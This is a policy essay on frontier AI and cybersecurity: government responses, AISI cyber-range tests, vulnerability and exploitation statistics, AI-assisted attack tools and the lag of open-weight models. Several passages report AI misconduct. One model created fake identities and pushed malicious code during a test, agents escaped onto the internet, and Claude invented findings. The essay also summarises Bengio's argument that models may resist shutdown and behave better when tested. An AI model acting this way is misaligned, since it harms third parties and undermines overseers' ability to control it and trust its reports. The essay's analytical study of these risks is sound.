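Some critics divide policies for dangerous AI into two kinds. Nonproliferation means trying to limit who has a capability, for example through licences or export controls. Resilience means making misuse less damaging, on the assumption that the capability will spread. These critics prefer resilience for three main reasons. Controls on knowledge and software are hard to enforce, and one leak can defeat them. Concentrating powerful models in a few companies creates single points of failure. And requests to a model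 often lack the context that would show whether they are harmful. A recruiter or a criminal could request a polite email asking someone to open an attachment. Email filters and access controls can stop the attack whichever model wrote the message.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the cyber agencies' advice is sound and the Commerce Department's order was a mistake. A government could reply that the two policies work together, because restricting access for a few weeks gives defenders time to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when restrictions last for months or when governments start to rely on them instead of making repairs.

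### When a warning becomes an emergency

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a political science theory of how an issue becomes a security issue, a process called securitisation. It begins with a "securitising move", in which someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts this claim and so tolerates measures that would normally be unacceptable. The theory explains how officials gain permission for such measures, but does not test whether the threat is real.

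The agencies' statement and the Commerce Department's letter came ten days apart and concerned the same capability, but the theory fits them very differently.

| | Commerce letter, 12 June | Joint statement, 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the declaration | The US commerce secretary | Six cyber agency heads |
| What was in danger | US national security | Companies' operations, finances and reputations |
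| Who had to accept it | Anthropic, then Congress, the courts and the public | Boards and executives |
| What it called for | A licence for every foreign user in the world | Patching, access controls and planning |
| Whether this broke with normal rules | Yes, lawyers called it unprecedented | No |

The agency heads describe a business risk, though they use emergency language such as "we must act now". Buzan and his co-authors point out that companies fail all the time in a market economy without anyone treating it as a threat to society's survival. The signatories also leave every decision to the people they address. This matches what Horne had told Sky News in April, that AI was not a national security threat at that point.

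On the technology policy site Techdirt, Mike Masnick wrote that the order in Lutnick's letter treated AI "like weapons". The order took effect at once, without published evidence, and stretched export law further than before. Masnick noted that some technology investors cheered it, though they had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models. Security specialists and allied governments did not accept it, and Commerce withdrew it after 18 days.

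The theory fits less neatly in one respect, since Lutnick did not have to win a public argument first. Congress had already given his department emergency powers over exports. Buzan and his co-authors allow for this, observing that states build permanent institutions for threats they expect to recur. Critics worry that such an institution can take in a new subject, here AI models, with little debate about whether it belongs there.

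### Who can check a secret threshold

Debate is harder still when the government keeps its standard secret. Suppose the NSA's tests put a model above the threshold because it found 40 flaws in a sample of government software. The developer might reply that a downloadable Chinese model finds 38 of them, so holding back its own product protects almost nobody. It can make this argument only if it knows the test and the result. Without knowing the standard, sceptics can't show that the threshold is too low, and people who fear AI can't show that it omits the worst risks.

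Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was tentatively positive about the executive order. But in *AI #171* he worried about classified testing and about giving the NSA too much responsibility and CAISI, the US government's civilian AI testing centre, too little. A civilian body could at least publish its methods while keeping the test questions secret.

Supervisors with security clearance could check the threshold on the public's behalf. The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, to which NTD mistakenly attributed the June statement, brings together the watchdogs of the five countries' intelligence agencies. Its members compare methods, discuss shared concerns and explore cooperation on reviews where their laws permit it. The council cannot order an agency to hand over documents or change a decision, so a national watchdog would have to conduct any investigation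 under its own country's powers.

Oversight bodies' powers leave gaps. American inspectors general could examine how the NSA ran its tests, but the intelligence community's inspector general does not supervise the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can review security work in any Canadian department, so it could examine how Ottawa used an American assessment, but not how the NSA reached it. Intelligence partners also usually forbid one another to pass on shared secrets without permission, so a Canadian reviewer who found a serious error might be unable to tell the public what it was.

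### When no human attacker is involved

Critics who find the alarm too narrow first object that neither the five governments' June statement nor the ministers' text from Sydney deals with loss of control, which means an AI system acting against the intentions of the people who run it, in ways they cannot readily stop. Both texts are about "malicious actors" and "adversaries".

A mild version of this has already happened in a British government test. In July, while the AI Security Institute was evaluating Mythos 5, the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). No hostile user asked for this, and a licence system would not have prevented it, because the people running the model were the sort of trusted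 partner that such a system approves.

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) describes agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others that hacked their way onto the open internet over a few months. Johnson also interviewed specialists who think people draw the wrong lesson from these incidents. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne objects to using them as "an excuse" for predictions of doom. Matt Tait, who used to work at GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because the models need machines that exist only in data centres.

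Tait's point counters the fear that nobody could switch off an escaped model, but it applies less to the GitHub incident, in which the model did not need to move its parameters. An agent can cause trouble across the internet while running on its owner's computers, and the owner can stop it only after noticing.

Martin criticised the AI companies' chief executives for presenting such behaviour as inevitable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the attack would work, last or escape the police. Others make the same complaint about the June statement, and Amodei's claim is much larger, so it needs much more evidence.

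Governments may also create the problem themselves. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will build fully autonomous cyber weapons and that specialists have paid too little attention to the risk of losing control of them. They propose political agreements, AI defences and the ability to run essential services without computers. The June statement mentions AI-enabled attacks only by adversaries and malicious actors, a notable omission given that the Five Eyes include some of the world's most capable hacking agencies.

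### What the governments have said elsewhere

The five governments have acknowledged these risks elsewhere. All five signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024, in which ministers recognised that a model might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They also agreed to work towards thresholds for severe risks. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film, but that his agency was considering future risks from autonomous AI systems that might escape human control.

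The cyber agencies addressed a smaller version of the problem in their May guidance on AI agents. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour, though this sacrifices some speed and capability. The agencies' wider advice also helps. A well-divided hospital network, for example, slows an intruder whether a criminal sent it or it is an agent acting on its own. But the hospital's defences do not make the developer's own laboratory safer.

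The agencies' approach is less suited to biological misuse than to cyberattacks. A hospital can restore its servers from backups after a cyberattack, but deaths from an epidemic can't be reversed. Even with enormous resources, the first Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 took about 11 months to go from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval. Schneier wants governments to apply the urgency of the June statement to "every risk that AI heightens, not just cybersecurity".

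The threshold in Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing viruses could fall below it. Anthropic chose to reduce the biology skills in Fable 5. Washington has relied on other controls, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. There is a reasonable case for putting hacking first, because a model can carry out a cyber attack from start to finish on computers, whereas someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. That is a reason to give biology less attention, but hardly a reason to leave it out of a joint threshold.

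### The case for binding limits

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, thinks better defences and pre-release tests will not be enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Developers increasingly train models to pursue goals over long periods. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, because both help it succeed. Tests may miss this if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better. Bengio would rather build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, and use them to keep other models in check.

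In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. American export controls and early access programmes instead govern who may use a finished model. If the model itself is the danger, the risk begins while its developer is still training and testing it, so a limit has to apply earlier.

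Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned this position into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Such a ban is hard to draft because a broad definition of the forbidden traits would cover useful products already on sale, while waiting for unmistakable superintelligence would mean acting too late.

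Rivalry is the other main obstacle, since a country that stops alone may fall behind one that does not. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. A rule that only today's largest developers could afford to meet would entrench those laboratories, and a ban aimed at keeping China behind would escalate the rivalry.

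The alliance would also need the agreement of the United States, the member least keen on binding limits, to enforce them where the strongest models are made. Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand could all prohibit superintelligence without stopping the American companies closest to building it. They could still refuse to buy products from developers that ignored such limits, or press for a treaty.

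## Do frontier models help attackers more than defenders?

For now, AI probably helps attackers more than it helps most defenders. But a few very large software makers are benefiting greatly from it, and over several years they could shift the advantage to defenders. Much of the dispute over restriction and access depends on this question. Withholding models leaves hospitals more exposed if the models mainly help defenders, but even a few weeks' delay is useful if they mainly help attackers.

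### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests are the clearest evidence of what a model can do, but they don't show whether anyone is using it that way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs them on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack. The testers give the model a goal, leave it to work alone and count how often it succeeds.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a small company network in which testers had planted a weak route. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly. It still could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, as Digital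 Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no earlier model had finished. AISI described both networks as small and undefended, and the models began with a foothold inside them.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
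| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

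Ten attempts are too few for close comparisons, and the rise from three successes to six could well be luck. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is firmer evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about one time in 20.

AISI intended Zero Energy to be much harder than its earlier ranges. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, system management and research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a route through it. The models started without login credentials and had to take administrative control of the research section.

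Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour, $50 run in the headlines was the best of the twelve. Hutchins had cited an estimate of $8,000 to $42,000 for each of Mythos' successes in April, on an easier network. The costs may have been calculated differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the Mythos estimate is at least 47 times GPT-6.2 Astra's median.

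Several conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest list:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.
- The computers ran automated security software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intruder.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start.
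- The testers had turned off one built-in Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September onwards.

The configuration error limits what a hospital can learn from the test about dividing its network. In April, such divisions often stopped Mythos. The Astra models got through a divided network, but they did not have to break through its outer boundary first. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

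Other conditions made the task harder for the models. The models had no internet access or human help, and the network was small, which gave them fewer ways in. AISI therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, found a large but less complete improvement on a broader set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against the fully hardened targets. A perfect score on one simulated company therefore does not mean that the model can break into every network.

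All of these tests measure attack, and there is much less evidence on defence. AISI used frontier models to look for faults in its own cloud systems and found some settings that needed correcting. Methods that took more human work gave clearer and more useful results. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* says the government is also trying out such models in its own cyber defence. Neither exercise measured whether a defender using a model could stop an attacker using one.

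### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Counts of vulnerabilities and patches come from real software, so they show whether its makers are repairing it. They are a poor measure of harm, because one flaw may never hurt anyone while another lets criminals into thousands of companies.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The figures come from VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. As late as July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a revised forecast of about 66,000 for the year.

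Attackers are known to exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that has stayed fairly steady during 2026. At that rate, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 flaws also doubles the number exploited, from about 700 to 1,400. The rise since 2025 is probably smaller, because VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the share at 1.9% in the first half of that year. At 1.9%, 50,000 flaws would have included about 950 exploited ones, so 1,400 would be an increase of roughly half.

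Most of the increase seems to have come after June. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. If that was 1.4% of the flaws recorded by then, about 35,000 had been recorded, and another 65,000 followed in the next four and a half months. If the share stayed the same, the number of newly exploited flaws rose from about 80 a month to about 200. This is only an estimate from rounded percentages, and a direct count for the second half of the year would be much better evidence.

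The count has weaknesses. It includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, so it may miss a careful spy's work. It also includes older flaws that attackers have only now begun to use. Changes in how people report vulnerabilities have raised the total number reported, which would lower the exploited share even if attackers were just as active.

The evidence on speed is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, close to the comparison figures in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. The 80-day median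 is also much longer than the 10 hours that Burke, the Australian minister, quoted in Sydney, although the two figures measure different intervals.

Attackers were not yet exploiting large numbers of vulnerabilities discovered with AI tools. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 such vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities.

The strongest evidence that frontier models favor defenders comes from Microsoft. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year and about seven times as many as in its June release. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Each fix protects every customer who installs it and forces attackers who relied on that flaw to find another.

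Few software makers have Microsoft's staff, and many flaws are in free software that a handful of volunteers maintain. By mid-2026 Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 published vulnerabilities to them. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

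The true share of flaws fixed may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some of the reports may be duplicates or too minor to fix. But users remain exposed until the maintainer fixes a flaw, and an attacker with a similar model may find it too. If attackers rediscovered one in ten of the 4,866, they would have nearly 490 flaws, about as many as VulnCheck saw newly exploited in the first half of the year.

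### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports of real intrusions are the most direct evidence that AI is helping attackers, but outsiders usually have to take the word of one company or agency.

| Case | What happened | Who vouches for the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | A criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations | Anthropic, whose Claude Code tool the criminal used |
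| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Hackers attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few | Anthropic, which blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group |
| South Korean financial firms, 2026 | Thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people | The FBI |
| Customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, 2026 | Intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems | The FBI |
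| British organisations in several sectors, since September 2026 | "A marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks | The NCSC, without figures |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Staff systems suffered more than 10 days of disruption | The Commission |
| Government and critical infrastructure worldwide, since October 2026 | Largely automated campaigns | The FBI, without naming victims |

Anthropic had the records of what its model did in the 2025 cases, but it is not a neutral source. It estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the espionage campaign, with people making a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated or invented some of its findings, so the hackers had to check its work.

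Most of the 2026 cases involve ARTEX, a free tool that turns a language model into a hacking agent. Its developer, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as a Chinese security engineer, published it that summer for testing networks and withdrew it in October after criminals misused it, but others already had copies. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both criminals and states have used it, and that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The full alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists healthcare and energy among the sectors under attack.

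ARTEX weakens Hutchins' argument that criminals would rather buy ready-made services than build AI tools, because they can now download the AI tool ready-made.

On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the bureau's warning to other tools of this kind. The title overstates the evidence, since the bureau applies "super intelligence" to agents like ARTEX. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI does not say how many incidents there were. CISA said that week that it had responded to such incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure operators, so the FBI is not the only agency reporting them.

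The Commission's case is the best confirmed, because the victim itself described an "AI-generated cyber campaign". It was the first attack with an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, but the Commission's spokesman did not name it. Alexander Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) adds that the Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so its own response may have caused some of the disruption. Investigators had found no broad theft of staff data.

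The NCSC says these tools help attackers by searching exhaustively, learning from failures immediately and costing little to run. But in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers mostly use cheap open-weight models or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. Their agents also generate a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect if somebody is watching.

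The models tested in laboratories are mostly different from those used in the reported attacks. AISI's strongest results concern OpenAI's best models with the safeguards off, while the NCSC describes weaker models finding forgotten passwords and unprotected systems. The NCSC's evidence shows that AI already helps attackers, but gives little indication of how much more harm they would do with a frontier model.

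### Outages without an attacker

In mid-November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA had a series of failures, and a network fault led the US aviation regulator to ground flights nationwide for longer than at any time in 25 years. Many people suspected an attack because the FBI had just published its first ARTEX alert. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of an attack or of any link between the failures. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) also found that officials had not connected any of the outages to the tool.

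AI may still have contributed to the outages by prompting a rush to patch. The NSA said its systems failed during scheduled maintenance, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the failure to work on flaws that AI had found. The NSA was one of the six agencies that called for faster patching in June. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, so hurried patching of AI-found flaws explains at most some of the outages.

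More patches mean more chances to break something, even if each patch is as reliable as before. Suppose one update in 500 causes a serious outage. An organisation that installs 20 updates a month can expect an outage about every two years, but at 140 a month it can expect one about every three and a half months. Bundling updates and testing them first both reduce this risk, but testing delays patches, and the agencies want organisations to patch faster. Faster patching reduced exposure in the hospital calculation, but it also raises the risk of an outage, so a hospital may reasonably patch its internet-facing servers within hours and take longer over the machines that keep patients alive.

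### How well "months, not years" has held up

The June forecast was right about capability. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November, less than five months after the statement, and the model broke into a hardened network on every attempt. Progress also exceeded AISI's expectations, a fair substitute for the unnamed industry expectations in the statement. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and the spring models progressed faster than even that estimate, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in December that the institute had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer".

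The forecast that AI would transform attacks has held up less well so far. In late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Two months later the NCSC reported its marked rise and dated it to September, about three months after the statement, which fits the timetable. But it is hard to call attacks transformed when they use familiar weaknesses and basic security can stop nearly all of them. In the published accounts, none of the 2026 cases depended on a new flaw found by a frontier model.

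The warning that assumptions about risk can go out of date within months has also proved sound. In April a board could fairly have assumed that no model would reliably get through a hardened network on its own. The NCSC responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC now thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. Its advice is mostly unchanged, but it wants organisations to act faster. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the advice includes reducing internet exposure and patching within hours.

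The June statement was more than marketing, although governments had not been crippled by Christmas. The worst may still be ahead, given the NCSC's separate forecast for critical infrastructure by 2028.

### Why attackers gain first

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September why attackers benefit more in the short term. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit either works or doesn't. It can fail a thousand times with little consequence and try again. A defender's agent seldom gets such a signal, since a network that shows no sign of attack may still have an intruder nobody has noticed.

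Mistakes also do more harm to the defender. A bad guess by an attacker's agent makes the attack fail, but doctors lose access to their records if the hospital's agent blocks the wrong connection. Someone therefore has to approve each risky step, which slows the defence to human speed. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and says autonomous defence cannot yet be relied on. His agency is building a national system of this kind, called Cyber Shield, so he has no obvious reason to understate what the technology can do.

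The imbalance is worst for small organisations. A large bank has people watching its network day and night who have a good chance of noticing a noisy AI agent, while a small water company may have nobody watching. A test with no active defenders is quite realistic for the water company, though AISI's critics can fairly call it unrealistic for the bank.

Cheaper attacks also make more targets worth attacking. Suppose one small clinic in 20 pays a ransom of $50,000, so each attempt earns a criminal $2,500 on average. If an attempt takes $10,000 of skilled labour, the criminal will leave small clinics alone. If an agent does the work for $500, the clinics become profitable targets even though their defences haven't changed. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once, which would make such low-cost attacks possible.

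Defensive AI does less for a small organisation such as a clinic. A clinic does not write the software it uses, so it cannot fix the flaws a model finds there, and it may have no specialist to check the model's findings. AISI got its best results on its own systems when skilled people did more of the work, and small organisations lack such people. They will benefit mainly through their suppliers, when a company like Microsoft finds a flaw before attackers do and the fix installs automatically.

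### Whether defenders can win in the long run

Frontier models could favor defenders because software makers can use them to search their code for flaws before they sell it, with full access to the source and as many attempts as they can afford. If they find nearly everything that an attacker's model could find, attackers will have few flaws left to exploit. But AI also helps people write new code much faster, which introduces new flaws.

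A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let *a* be the number of serious flaws that programmers add to a product each year, and *r* the share of the existing flaws that its maker finds and fixes in a year. The number of flaws then settles at:

a / r

If a product gains 100 new flaws a year and its makers fix 10% of the existing flaws each year, the total settles at 1,000. Suppose AI doubles the new flaws to 200 a year. If it also raises the share fixed each year to 40%, the total falls towards 500. If makers find more flaws but still fix only 10% a year, the total climbs towards 2,000.

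Even in the good outcome, the product would go from 1,000 flaws to about 600 in three years, and attackers could use better models throughout that time. Customers would also have to install the fixes. The hospital's old scanner, whose maker no longer issues fixes, would stay as vulnerable as it is today.

Microsoft's October release looks like the start of the good outcome, while the Glasswing ledger looks more like the bad one. Both could continue for years, with heavily maintained products becoming safer and neglected ones staying full of flaws that any competent model can find. In that case, AI would help defenders most by writing and testing fixes, since finding flaws is no longer the slow part.

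### Measurements that would decide it

Better measurements could settle much of the disagreement, and none of them requires new science.

| Measurement | Attackers are ahead if | Defenders are ahead if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat Zero Energy against a security team, with and without AI tools | The model usually reaches its goal before the team can stop it | The team with AI tools usually stops it |
| Compare the flaws attackers use with those already reported to makers | Attackers often use flaws that were waiting for a fix | Makers have usually fixed the flaws before attackers find them |
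| Time how long a patch takes to reach most machines, and how long attackers take to exploit the flaw | Exploits usually come first | Patches usually come first |
| Count successful intrusions per 1,000 organisations, by size and sector | The rate rises as models improve | The rate stays level or falls |

The last measurement matters most, because it counts harm whatever tool the attacker used. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC describes is not a substitute, because it can happen without any increase in harm. If a criminal who used to break into ten companies a year by hand now uses an agent to break into the same ten, AI-assisted attacks go up by ten but total break-ins stay the same. If the agent lets the criminal break into 50, total break-ins rise by 40, and a breakdown by size would show whether the additional victims were large organisations such as banks or small ones such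 as clinics.

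## Can access be restricted for long enough to matter?

Holding back a frontier model protects people only while attackers lack an equivalent, and only if defenders use that time to fix their systems. Just under five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, anyone could download a Chinese model about as good at building exploits. Governments may be able to extend such a lead, but they can also waste it by keeping the model from too many defenders.

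### When a head start pays

Restricting access to a model helps more if the lead lasts longer and approved defenders fix a larger share of critical systems before it ends, but it does more harm as the number of defenders who have to do without the model grows.

Suppose a new model can find flaws in 1,000 critical systems, and defenders who have the model can fix all the systems at a steady pace over ten months. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, the average system is exposed for five months, for a total of 5,000 months of exposure.

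Now suppose the government approves the defenders of 300 systems, and attackers get an equivalent model six months later. By then the approved defenders have fixed 180 of their systems, and total exposure across the 300 falls from 1,500 months to 240. The other 700 systems are no worse off than before if their defenders get the model when the attackers do. Each extra month those defenders wait adds 700 months of exposure.

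| Lead over attackers | Exposure saved for the 300 approved systems | How long the other 700 can wait after the lead ends before the restriction does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 540 months | about 3 weeks |
| 4 months | 960 months | about 6 weeks |
| 6 months | 1,260 months | about 8 weeks |
| 8 months | 1,440 months | about 9 weeks |

Approving more defenders helps a great deal. With 600 approved systems and a six-month lead, the saving doubles to 2,520 months, and the remaining 400 systems could wait about six months before the restriction did net harm. But a longer list gives attackers more accounts to steal, so the government can't keep extending the list without shortening the lead.

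### How far behind the rivals are

The strongest models outside Washington's control are mostly Chinese and open-weight. To measure how far they trail, testers find an older closed model that performs equally well and count the months between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives two such comparisons for GLM-5.2, which China's Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. The model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks, but on simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

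The American testing centre CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, but thought its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Zhipu released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry compared it with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

| Date in 2026 | Tester | Open-weight models | Skill | Months behind |
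|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | about 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | The best since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The British testers had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it seems to have narrowed. But the measured gap depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. The British testers cautioned that their own figures may overstate the gap, because they did not try every way of getting the best out of the open models.

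The gap also depends on the kind of hacking. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Finding flaws is the skill defenders need most, and it has already spread. The closed models still lead at building reliable exploits, which matters more to attackers.

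That lead is over Anthropic's newer model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in a comparison by Anthropic researchers, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for the older Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic had not expected a rival so soon. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, predicted that models at Mythos' level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. It took about three months.

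The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China drew a stronger conclusion in November, writing in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cyber security. They rely on Anthropic's comparison, which supports a lead of about five months in building exploits. Barry's broader measure still gives six or seven months. An open model can also match an older model on average but fail at harder work. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

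### Was Mythos only slightly ahead?

The security experts who opposed the June ban described Anthropic's models as only an incremental advance over rivals, including the freely available Kimi 2.7. Tests of Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi 2.7, suggest that the experts were wrong about the comparison with Kimi, at least for building exploits.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 took full control through none of them, while the best American models did so through 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi 2.7 is unlikely to have done better than Kimi K3, which replaced it.

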